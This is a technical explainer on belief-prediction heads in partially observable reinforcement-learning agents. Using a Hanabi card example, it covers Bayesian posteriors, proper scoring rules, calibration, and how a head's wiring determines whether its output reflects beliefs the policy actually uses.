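# Belief-prediction heads in reinforcement-learning agents: do they reveal what the policy believes?

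## What is a belief head, and why not read beliefs from actions?

A belief head is an extra output on the neural network of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program trained by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Many such agents observe only part of their situation. For example, a robot cannot see behind a closed door, and a card player cannot see all the cards. The belief head uses what the agent has observed so far to produce a probability distribution over the facts the agent cannot observe. Researchers add belief heads partly because the extra training can help the agent learn, and partly because the output looks like a readout of what the agent believes, though this second reason is contentious.

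### Acting without seeing everything

The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of that state, and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The hidden state is whatever the agent cannot observe. Since a single observation is rarely enough to decide what to do, the agent needs its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode.

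A history makes some hidden states likelier than others, and probability theory fixes by how much. The posterior is the correct distribution over the hidden state given the history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write it as b(s) = p(s | η), with η for the history and s for a state. Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time. If the agent starts from b, takes action a and then observes o′, the new distribution is

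b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ after action a, and O is the probability of observing o′ in state s′. The sum uses the old distribution to predict how likely each new state is after the action. The factor in front then reweights each state by how likely the agent's observation is in that state.

The posterior is also a sufficient statistic for acting well, meaning it contains everything in the history that affects the best achievable future reward. If two histories lead to the same posterior, the same action is best after both, so an ideal agent could discard its history and keep only the posterior. Practical agents seldom compute it because doing so requires full knowledge of T and O and becomes intractable when there are many states.

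### The trunk and its heads

Engineers instead give the agent a memory and let training determine what goes into it. A set of shared layers, the trunk, turns the history into a vector of numbers called the features. The trunk is usually a recurrent network, which at every step combines its previous internal vector with the latest action and observation to produce a new one. (Many papers also call this vector a "hidden state", which is easy to confuse with the hidden facts of the world.) Small output layers, the heads, take the features as input. The policy head turns them into a choice of action. A value head estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

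Reward is the only training signal here, with no separate target for beliefs, and training adjusts every weight according to whether the resulting actions earned reward. Like a Bayesian update, the trunk's update combines the old summary with new evidence to produce a new one, so something like a posterior may well form in the features. But no unit is labeled "probability that the door is locked", and the designer doesn't know where to look. Hu and Foerster (2020), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rely on recurrent networks to learn such summaries implicitly and remark that they are "unlikely to recover exact beliefs". Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, treats reward and knowledge of the state as separate measurements, since an agent can have either without the other.

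A belief head gets the missing label from the simulator in which the agent trains. The simulator stores the full state, including hidden information such as the cards it dealt, so the training program can copy the true hidden state and use it as the head's target. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the head gave to the truth. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the correct probability. The policy never receives the target as an input, and after training the head predicts from the features alone.

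Hu and Foerster's agent for the card game Hanabi has an optional belief head. Players cannot see their own cards, so the head predicts whether each one is playable, discardable or unknown. The training program adds the head's average cross-entropy to the reinforcement-learning loss. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a "belief decoder", which predicts the motion and reward of an agent's teammates from the agent's recurrent vector. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a variant that can be trained to predict the mean and spread of the posterior, where the simulator can provide them.

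In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) train agents on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent sees a five-by-five window and isn't told the goal or the rules. One trunk feeds a policy head, a value head and a third head that fills in a short templated description of the agent's position, its goal and current subgoal, whether its last action made progress, and what it is carrying. The description runs to 90 tokens, of which 24 vary. Nasir and colleagues call it "a readable account of what the agent believes at every step". That is a strong description, because no later computation in the agent uses this output, and the third head has no effect on how the agent acts after training. The progress slot doesn't describe the world, since its label comes from the agent's own value estimates and the third head is therefore learning to predict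 something based on the value head's output.

### Hanabi and a single hidden card

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build one stack per colour, in rank order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to 25. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*,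 calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify both colour and rank for the 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore infer more from an action than its literal content. For example, a player told only that one of their cards is red may reason that a partner would be unlikely to use a token on it unless it were playable, and play it.

The running example is a simplified version of that decision. An agent holds one hidden card, playable with probability p. Playing it earns +1 if it is playable and −2 if it is not, and passing earns 0. The expected reward for playing is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so the agent should play only when p exceeds 2/3.

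Now suppose that a partner can see the card, that half of all such cards are playable, and that the partner hints at 90% of the playable ones and 30% of the others. After a hint, the posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the agent should play. If the same hint comes from a partner who hints at playable and unplayable cards equally often, the posterior stays at 0.5, and the agent should pass. The correct probability therefore depends on the partner's policy as well as on the cards. Hu and Foerster give the general rule, which is to weight each possible course of the game by the probability that the partner's policy would have produced the observed action in it. They also show that the random moves an agent makes to explore during training make this inference less informative. If a partner moves entirely at random, the posterior equals the prior.

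### Three things called "the agent's belief"

The phrase covers three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The posterior is a fact about the situation, determined by the history, the rules and everyone's policies. In the example, it would be 0.75 even if the agent chose its actions by flipping a coin.

The decodable belief is what some readout can extract from the agent's features. A belief head is one such readout. Another is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher later fits to the features. If the head outputs 0.75, the features and the head's own weights together contain enough information to compute 0.75, but this does not show that any other part of the network computes it.

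The action-guiding belief is the estimate, if there is one, that the agent's choice of action depends on, so the agent would have passed if that estimate had been lower.

Work on language models draws similar distinctions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, distinguish the true posterior, the agent's subjective belief, and the probability the model outputs when asked for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An accurate representation would fail the use requirement if it played no part in producing the output.

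In the card example, the three can disagree in two ways. The policy head may have learned to play a card only after two hints, so the agent passes at a posterior of 0.75 even though the belief head correctly outputs 0.75. Anyone reading the belief head would have predicted a play. Or the belief head may be badly trained and output 0.5, while the policy head uses a good estimate that the belief head failed to extract. Telling a bluff from an honest mistake depends on the same distinctions.

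### Why actions do not settle the matter

Inferring an agent's belief from its actions instead of from a head requires an assumption about how the agent weighs the outcomes. If a good play gains g and a bad one loses l, the agent should play only when p is above l / (g + l). The game's payoffs put this threshold at 2/3, so an agent that plays must have put p above 2/3 only if it weighs the outcomes as the rules do. Similarly, an agent that passes may put p at 0.5 and use the rules' weights, or it may put p at 0.8 and weigh a failed play at −5, which raises its threshold to 5/6.

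Economists have long faced this problem. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and argued for measuring expectations directly, as subjective probabilities. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem by counting unknowns. In a decision problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a complete description of behaviour has 20 free numbers. By the paper's formula, the rewards, the discount on future reward and the beliefs about how actions change the state have 321 between them, so many different combinations produce identical behaviour. In the extreme case, Yamin and colleagues note, if preferences may depend on the observation itself, one can explain any behaviour without assuming the agent has any beliefs about the hidden state.

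A fair reply is that an artificial agent, unlike a shopper, has a reward that somebody wrote down. Known rewards do help. Rawat and Rust cite work that recovers professional tennis servers' beliefs about where to serve by assuming, reasonably, that a server wants to win the game, and by placing some restrictions on the form those beliefs can take. The same approach might seem to work for the card player, whose payoffs are +1, −2 and 0.

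One problem is that a single act gives only an inequality, so an agent that plays at p = 0.7 looks the same as one that plays at p = 0.99. A policy that chooses with some randomness provides more information about p. In the softmax model that Rawat and Rust describe, the logarithm of the odds of playing over passing equals the difference in expected reward divided by σ, a measure of how noisy the choice is. If the agent plays 60% of the time, then p ≈ 0.80 with σ = 1 but p ≈ 0.68 with σ = 0.1, and the behaviour at this one decision doesn't reveal σ.

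A larger problem is that reading beliefs from actions assumes the policy maximises the reward it trained on. Training moves a network toward that maximum but stops short of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a person's reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. The same problem arises when the reward is known and the belief is not. A card player might have learned only to play whatever card its partner has just pointed at. If the partner's hints are usually good, this habit scores fairly well, and an observer who assumes the player maximises reward will infer a probability above 2/3, which the network may never have computed.

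Decision theorists since Ramsey have reconstructed people's beliefs from their preferences among many bets. In the simple version that Herrmann and Levinstein give, a person chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A policy cannot respond to a new bet if it was trained on one fixed set of payoffs and has no input that describes any other. But researchers have complete access to the network's internals. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar argument for looking inside language models, where behavioural evidence is limited and internal access is excellent. A belief head is one way of looking inside that is built into the network from the start.

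However, the policy may not use the belief that the head reports. Two card-playing agents could have the same trunk design and the same heads but produce their outputs differently. In the first, the trunk computes a 0.75 probability that the card is playable, and both the policy head and the belief head use that estimate. In the second, the policy head plays any hinted card, while the belief head separately combines the hint with the partner's known tendencies to get 0.75. Both agents output 0.75 and play the card, so these results don't show whether the policy acts on the reported belief or ignores it.

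## What does a proper scoring rule make a head report?

In both of those agents, the belief head outputs 0.75 because its training loss is lowest there. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a reported probability and the actual outcome and returns a number. Treat that number as a penalty, so that lower is better. Write S(r, y) for the penalty on reporting probability r that a hidden card is playable, with y = 1 if it is playable and y = 0 if it isn't. When the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

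p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

A rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected penalty than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) use this penalty convention in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, which only reverses the inequality.

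Two strictly proper rules matter most here:

- The log score is −ln r if the card is playable and −ln(1 − r) if it isn't. This is the cross-entropy loss on which belief heads usually train, and its unit is the nat.
- The Brier score is (r − y)², the squared distance between the report and the outcome.

### Why the true probability costs least

For the log score, the expected penalty is L(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its derivative is

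L′(r) = (r − p) / (r(1 − r))

The denominator is positive for any r between 0 and 1, so the penalty falls while r is below p and rises once r is above it. The only minimum is at r = p. For the Brier score, expanding the expected penalty gives

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

No report can change the second term, and the first is zero only at r = p.

The table gives expected penalties when p = 0.7. The last column uses the plain distance between report and outcome, |r − y|.

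| Report | Log score (nats) | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Absolute error is an improper scoring rule. If an outcome is more likely than not, the expected error keeps falling as the report approaches 1, so a head trained on it would report certainty. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome the head rated likelier occurred, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all get the same score.

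### Where the rules come from

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that forecasters could not game. Under existing systems, a forecaster could sometimes score better by "hedging" than by forecasting what they expected. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the figures in the table. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

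Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to Good's 1952 lecture *Rational Decisions*, which proposed a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. In 1971, Savage developed scoring rules as a way to draw out a person's own probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a characterisation of proper scoring rules that covers very general kinds of outcome.

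The characterisation is that (apart from some technical conditions) every proper rule comes from a convex function. It is easiest to see with rewards. Choose a convex curve G on the interval from 0 to 1, and draw its tangent line at the reported value r. The forecaster's reward is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then the height of the line at the true probability p:

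G(r) + (p − r) · G′(r)

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the forecaster's expected score is at most G(p), which it gets by reporting p. If the curve is strictly convex, every other report has a lower expected score. The choice G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the log score, and G(p) = −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score. The gap between curve and tangent is the expected score lost by a wrong report. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 loses 0.154 nats under the log score, or 0.04 under the Brier score.

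### What a trained head converges to

Suppose a head receives identical features in 100 training situations, and the card is playable in 70 of them. For each example, gradient descent on the log score moves the head's log-odds in proportion to y − r, where r is the reported probability that the card is playable, and y is 1 if it is playable and 0 if it isn't. The 70 playable cards push the report up in proportion to 70(1 − r), and the other 30 push it down in proportion to 30r. These balance at r = 0.7, the frequency in the data.

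Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem. With a strictly proper rule, the expected score is lowest when the prediction for each value of the inputs equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given those inputs. A belief head's inputs are the features f and its outcome is the hidden state h, so the best possible report is

r*(h | f) = P_data(h | f)

P_data stands for frequencies in the play that generated the training data. A head flexible enough to represent this function will approach it, given enough data and successful optimisation.

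The formula conditions on the features, which may contain less information than the history. If the features keep all the information in the history about the hidden state, r* equals the posterior. Otherwise, r* is the average of the posteriors for all histories that the trunk maps to the same features, weighted by their probability. In the earlier example, the selective partner hints mostly at playable cards. The posterior is 0.75 after a hint and 0.125 after no hint, and the partner hints 60% of the time. If the features don't record whether there was a hint, the best report is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5 in both cases.

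In this formula, r* depends only on the features and the data, not on the policy's reasons for acting. If we replaced the policy head with one that reached the same actions by a different computation on the same features, the games would stay the same, and so would r*. The agent that acts on its estimate and the agent that plays any hinted card can therefore have identical belief heads.

Features can predict a fact without being anybody's opinion about it. This can be true even of the policy's own features, though the fact that reward shaped them is some reason to think the policy uses whatever they contain. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a commentary on the last part of Savage's paper, quotes his remark that the pain in a weatherman's big toe might conceivably be a better guide for planning picnics than the weatherman's opinion about the weather. A model trained to predict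 rain from the toe pain could score very well under a proper rule, but its forecasts would tell us nothing about what the weatherman expected.

### Elicitation needs someone who chooses

Economists describe proper scoring rules as a way to elicit beliefs, and it is easy to describe belief heads the same way. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, distinguish a person's true belief from the belief the person reports. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can report any probability, but if she wants the best expected score, she compares her options and reports 0.7. An observer can then infer her belief from her report, but only because she had a belief beforehand and wanted a good score.

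We can't infer a forecaster's belief from her report if she wants something other than the highest expected score. Carvalho and colleagues assume that she has no influence on the outcome and no stake in it, and the standard argument also requires her to be risk-neutral. They cite a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy that, under some utility functions, risk-averse people report probabilities closer to equal than they believe, and risk-seeking people report more extreme ones.

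A supervised head chooses nothing. Before training there is no private probability that its output could match or misstate. The training program adjusts weights to reduce the loss, and the output is whatever those weights compute. Carvalho and colleagues do say that risk neutrality is an acceptable assumption for computational agents, since one can program them. But that concerns software that selects a report to earn a payoff. The policy doesn't select the head's output, and in the usual design its reward doesn't include the head's score. (An agent rewarded for its reports does select them, and questions about incentives return.)

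Savage defined an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers" that someone consults in place of their own probabilities. This definition is loose enough to include a belief head. A head can be an excellent expert on the hidden card without being an expert on the policy.

### Calibration and informativeness

Researchers often check reported probabilities for calibration. A head is calibrated if the card is playable in 75% of the cases where the head reports 0.75, and likewise for every other number it reports. In the hint example, suppose one head always reports 0.5, while another reports 0.75 after a hint and 0.125 otherwise. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second would help anyone decide when to play.

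A proper score separates them. The constant head's expected penalty is 0.693 nats or 0.25 on the Brier score, against 0.488 nats or 0.156 for the other. The Brier score also splits neatly into parts:

expected Brier score = calibration error + base-rate uncertainty − resolution

Base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both heads. Resolution measures how much the true frequencies differ between reports. It is 0 for the constant head and 0.094 for the other. Brier warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that climatological forecasts, which give the historical frequency for the date, are calibrated by construction but often too vague to help.

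Forecasts can also be informative without being calibrated. Savage imagined an expert who always gives a very small probability to whatever happens, and to nothing else. He called this expert a "perfect fool", but anyone who learned the pattern could use the forecasts as well as an omniscient person's.

Ranking measures can miss errors in the size of the reported probabilities. AUROC, for example, is the chance that a randomly chosen playable card gets a higher report than a randomly chosen unplayable one. If a head's reports of 0.75 drop to 0.6 while its reports of 0.125 stay the same, its AUROC doesn't change, but a player who acts only on reports above 2/3 will now pass. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found a similar effect in language-model agents, where recalibrating the reported probabilities could change a proper score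 substantially and leave ranking measures nearly the same.

Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same situations, but agents with different policies play different games. If one team's hints reveal more, its belief head can have a lower loss without being any better at extracting information from its features.

### When the play changes

Savage worried about events that an expert's advice prevents anyone from observing. If a geologist says there is no oil and the company therefore doesn't drill, nobody can score the opinion. A simulator avoids this problem because it stores the hidden card whether or not the agent plays it. But the agents' behaviour still determines which situations occur and what a hint means in them.

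Raghu and colleagues make this dependence explicit. Their agents report the probability that a task will eventually succeed. The correct value is the probability of success given the history, under a fixed policy, and Raghu and colleagues stress that this is "not the agent's reported confidence".

A belief head trained with the selective partner still reports 0.75 when the hint comes from a partner who hints indiscriminately, although the correct probability is then 0.5. Its expected log score after such a hint is 0.837 nats, worse than the 0.693 it would get by reporting 0.5. Training on both partners doesn't fully solve this. If they hint equally often and the features don't reveal which partner is present, the best report is 0.625, which is correct for the mixture but not for either partner, and is below the threshold for playing.

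A similar problem arises within a single training run. Because the policies keep changing, a head trained on stored games fits a mixture of old and current play. Predictions for inputs that never occur in the data are also unconstrained, because Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem fixes the best prediction only for inputs that have some probability of appearing. After an unprecedented move, the head's output therefore depends on how the network generalises.

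### When the head is too simple

The theorem also assumes that the head can represent the right function. Suppose a card is playable when exactly one of two binary features is on, and all four combinations are equally common. A head with a single linear layer scores best by reporting 0.5 every time, even though the features determine the answer. A policy head with more layers could compute the answer from the same features and use it correctly, while the belief head's output carries no information about it.

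If no available report is exactly right, the best one can depend on the scoring rule. When the true probability is 0.1, a report of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a report of 0.25, but a worse expected log score, because the log penalty is infinite if the event occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

Schervish showed, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted sum of penalties from many simple decisions, one for each threshold q. In each decision, someone acts if the report exceeds q, losing q if they act and the event doesn't happen, or 1 − q if they hold back and it does. The card game is the case q = 2/3, with the stakes multiplied by three. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives most weight to those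 near 0 and 1.

The card player's best action changes only at a probability of 2/3. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.6 instead raises the expected log loss by 0.02 nats, while reporting 0.9 raises it by 0.15. But only the 0.6 report leads to the wrong action, because it falls below 2/3. A head with limited capacity may therefore lower its loss by refining probabilities that don't affect any action, while remaining inaccurate near 2/3.

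### One card at a time or the whole hand

Now suppose an agent holds two hidden cards. Given the history, exactly one is playable, and each is equally likely to be that one, so each is playable with probability 0.5. These single-card probabilities are the marginals, and the distribution over complete hands is the joint.

A factorised head predicts each card separately, and the natural way to get a joint distribution is to multiply its predictions. This gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including "both playable" and "neither playable", which are impossible. The head's marginals are exactly right, so it would pass a calibration check on individual cards. But the multiplied joint has a log loss of 1.386 nats, compared with 0.693 for the true joint.

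A card-by-card head, usually called autoregressive, uses the chain rule of probability:

P(h₁, h₂ | f) = P(h₁ | f) · P(h₂ | h₁, f)

An autoregressive head first gives the first card a probability of 0.5. It then takes that card's identity as an extra input and predicts the second card with certainty. During training, the simulator supplies the true first card. In use, the program supplies one sampled from the head's own prediction, so a mistake early in the hand can make the later predictions wrong. Some belief models for Hanabi work this way because a full table would be too large. A five-card hand with 25 possible identities per card has 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, combinations before any are ruled out, while a factorised head needs only 125 outputs.

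Multiplying the two marginals gives a 75% chance that the hand contains at least one playable card, when the true chance is 100%. If the policy acts as though a playable card were certain, an observer might conclude that it ignores the reported belief, when it could be acting on a correct joint belief that the factorised head cannot express.

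## How can a belief head be wired to the policy?

The training loss determines what a belief head will output, but how that output relates to the policy depends on the wiring. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs from its inputs. Tracing this pass shows whether the policy receives the belief estimate. In the backward pass, the training program works back from a loss to compute its gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change that loss. Tracing this pass shows which weights the prediction loss can alter.

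### Forward pass and gradients

Suppose the policy head and the belief head share a trunk. Write φ for the trunk's weights, f for its features, θ for the weights of the policy head and ψ for those of the belief head. If the designer adds the two losses together, the total is

L = L_RL(φ, θ) + λ · L_pred(φ, ψ)

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_pred is the prediction loss, and λ is the weight on prediction. The trunk's gradient then has two parts:

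∂L/∂φ = ∂L_RL/∂φ + λ · ∂L_pred/∂φ

When a belief head is co-trained, its loss updates the trunk as well as the head. To make the head read-only, the designer inserts a stop-gradient between the trunk and the head. It passes the trunk's output f forward unchanged but treats f as a constant in the backward pass, so the belief loss no longer contributes to the trunk's gradient. The belief head still learns, because its own weights come after the stop.

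The prediction loss L_pred doesn't contain θ in either version, so it never trains the policy head to use the information that the belief head uses.

Of the other two designs, one predicts beliefs with a separate network that shares no weights with the policy. In the other, belief as input, the policy computes its action from the belief estimate.

| Design | Weights the prediction loss changes | Weights the reward changes | What the policy reads |
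|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Belief network | Policy's trunk and head | Its own trunk's features |
| Read-only head | Belief head | Trunk and policy head | The shared features |
| Co-trained head | Belief head and trunk | Trunk and policy head | The shared features |
| Belief as input | Belief network | Policy, plus the belief network unless a stop-gradient prevents it | The belief estimate, usually with other inputs |

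### A separate network

An accurate prediction from a separate network shows what can be inferred from the history. Suppose the trunk of a card-playing policy discards all hints, so that its features don't distinguish a hinted card from any other. A separate network trained on the same games can still predict a probability of 0.75 after a hint. This prediction is a useful reference for what the policy could have known. Learned Belief Search uses a model of this kind in Hanabi.

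A belief head can be trained without a learned policy. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, trained a recurrent model on first-person views of a simulated city of coloured boxes. A hand-written program chose random destinations and walked between them. A decoder used the model's recurrent vector to draw a map of the city from above, adding each building as it came into view and keeping the ones that had gone out of view. The views and movements evidently contained enough information to work out the map, but the map can't show what a reward-trained agent believed, because the experiment didn't include one.

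Designers often want to train such a network on one policy's play and use it with another. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show when this is safe. Their agent has to work out an unknown task w, such as the location of a goal, from its own experience. The probability of a whole episode includes the agent's probability of choosing each action, but the agent chose without seeing w, so those factors are the same for every w and cancel. What remains is

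p(w | history) ∝ p(w) · Πₜ P(next state and reward at t | state, action, w)

The agent's policy cancels out, so old games give correct training targets for a new policy. A partner's hints in the card game don't cancel out, because the partner sees the card.

### Reading the trunk without changing it

A read-only head shows what the trunk retains. In 2016, Mirowski and colleagues used one on agents that learned to navigate mazes. They trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's position from the agent's features, and they blocked the classifier's gradients from reaching the rest of the network.

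*Neural belief states for partially observed domains* (Moreno, Humplik and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only a five-by-five window. The researchers trained some agents on reward alone and others with an additional prediction loss, then fitted a new decoder to each agent's recurrent state to predict the full maze. Predictions were best for the agent trained on the true state and worst for the one trained on reward alone. Moreno and colleagues concluded that agents trained only on reward often capture "rather limited notions of uncertainty about the world".

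A trunk can retain the information needed for a belief without computing the belief itself. If an agent plays every hinted card, its trunk needs to store only whether there was a hint, and a read-only head can turn that single bit into the correct probability, 0.75 or 0.125. The probability then exists only inside the belief head. A trunk could even store every observation and leave all the inference to a head with many layers. A simple head, such as Mirowski and colleagues' linear classifier, can do less inference, so its success is better evidence that the trunk computed the belief.

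When a belief head predicts poorly, the memory may also lack the information, or the head may be unable to extract it. Gregor and colleagues found that their map decoder did worse with a memory that keeps every past vector in its own slot than with one that merges new information into its existing contents. They suspected that the slots contained the information but that the decoder could not easily extract it. They also asked what should count as a belief state if a store of all past data contains everything a model can know.

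### Training the trunk to predict

Co-training a belief head with the policy makes the trunk retain the information the head needs, so the head's accuracy is poor evidence about what the agent learned from reward. If λ is large enough, the trunk will store the hidden card even if the policy head gives those features no weight.

This design grew out of auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that give an agent something to learn from when rewards are rare. Jaderberg and colleagues' UNREAL agent (2016) learned to predict upcoming rewards and to control changes in the pixels it saw, and Mirowski and colleagues' maze agent learned to predict depth. The losses from these tasks changed the layers shared with the policy, but the outputs were not posteriors over a hidden state.

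Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, made the belief itself the auxiliary target. Their simulator computes the exact posterior b at every step, and the head learns to reproduce it. The augmented loss is

L⁺ = L + H(b, b̂)

H is the cross-entropy between the exact posterior b and the head's report b̂, with no weighting coefficient (λ = 1). Most belief heads train on the true hidden state instead, which is one sample from the posterior. The same report is optimal for both targets, but the exact posterior gives a less noisy signal. The policy and the value estimate have separate trunks in this agent, so each trunk gets its own belief head and receives that head's gradient. The robot doesn't need either report to act.

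In Hallway-2, a navigation task with very noisy observations, the method raised the average return from 0.10 to 0.35, matching a leading planning program. It was the only method that succeeded every time in all three simulated touch tasks, such as finding and grasping the top plate of a stack. The learned policies also succeeded every time on a physical robot. In one of the tasks, the predicted beliefs closely matched the exact ones.

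The policy may not be acting on those accurate beliefs, because a co-trained head can raise an agent's reward without the policy using its report as a belief. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent whose input was the exact posterior. It did much worse than the belief-grounded agent on the touch tasks, where the only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt. Adding a belief head to this agent closed roughly half the gap, even though the head only had to reproduce the network's own input and so could not have supplied new information about the hidden state. Their explanation for the original gap is that the prediction loss keeps improving the features while the agent is earning no reward.

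A single agent can contain both co-trained and read-only heads. Gregor and colleagues trained agents on reward and also trained the shared recurrent network to predict future frames. A separate decoder read the agent's position and a map of its surroundings from that network without affecting the network's training. The choice of co-training loss affected what the decoder could find. In the simulated city, a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell the correct future from other examples, gave the best position estimates but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues hypothesize that an accurate position is enough to tell one moment from another, so the loss did little to make the network encode a map.

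### Overwriting the report

Suppose an experimenter changes a belief head's output from 0.75 to 0.1 just before the agent acts. If the head is read-only or co-trained, the action stays the same, because the policy head computes it from f and θ, and changing the belief head's output changes neither.

Editing the belief head's output would leave the action unchanged even in an agent that acts on exactly the estimate this head outputs. The estimate is in the features that both heads take as input, and the edit doesn't change those features. The unchanged action is therefore no evidence that the policy doesn't use the belief. A useful intervention has to change the features that the policy takes as input.

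However, if the program feeds the report back into the trunk at the next step, the report can affect later actions, which makes the design a form of belief as input.

### Giving the belief to the policy

A belief head's output can be an input to the policy, which lets the reported belief affect the action. Pritz and Leung (2025) use this design in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. Their agents first move at random while the simulator records the true states, and a belief model learns to predict the state from each agent's history. During the reinforcement learning that follows, each agent's action values depend on its current observation and the belief estimate, and the losses update the value and transition networks but not the belief model. Because those networks have no memory, anything missing from the current observation can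 affect the choice of action only through the belief estimate.

In one task, three corners of a grid hold treasure boxes, only one of which gives a reward, and an oracle in the fourth corner shows which one for a single step. Before an agent consults the oracle, the average belief lies near the midpoint of the three boxes, with a wide spread. Afterwards, the average beliefs separate clearly by box. Averaged over three training runs, the agents did better than two recurrent baselines in this task and two others.

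They did poorly in a fourth task, HoneyComb. Ten agents move on a hexagonal field, and the eight that don't know which corners give the highest reward must infer it from the movements of the two that do. But the belief model was trained on random movement, which carries no information about the corners. Pritz and Leung blame this training data, although the recurrent baselines also did poorly. An inaccurate belief in this design deprives the policy of information it needs, which would not happen with a read-only head.

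Pritz and Leung adapted their method from *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The earlier method learns a compact encoding of the hidden parts of the state that matter for reward, then gives the policy a belief over that encoding. This makes the input smaller, but the encoding has no labelled entry such as "this card is playable", so a person can't read the belief directly.

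A policy that receives a readable belief as input may still give it little weight. For example, a card player that receives both the probability 0.75 and a "hinted" flag can learn to rely on the flag and give the probability a weight near zero.

One experiment in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) comes close to showing that a policy uses its belief input. One player must find out which of two doors hides a tiger. Each time she listens, she has a 50% chance of hearing a growl that reveals the door. A second player hears whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and earns a reward for guessing whether the first player will open a door or listen again. The second player's policy receives samples from a model of what the first player believes.

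With ten samples at a time, the two cases look different. After a growl, all ten samples are the same door, because the first player is certain. After silence, each sample is equally likely to be left or right, and the chance that all ten match is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. A single sample is left half the time and right half the time in both cases, so it contains no information about what the first player knows. Agents whose belief model learned from ten samples solved the game, and those whose model learned from one sample failed badly. A policy that could use the growl directly would not have needed the samples, so the failure suggests that the policy depended on them.

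### Side connections

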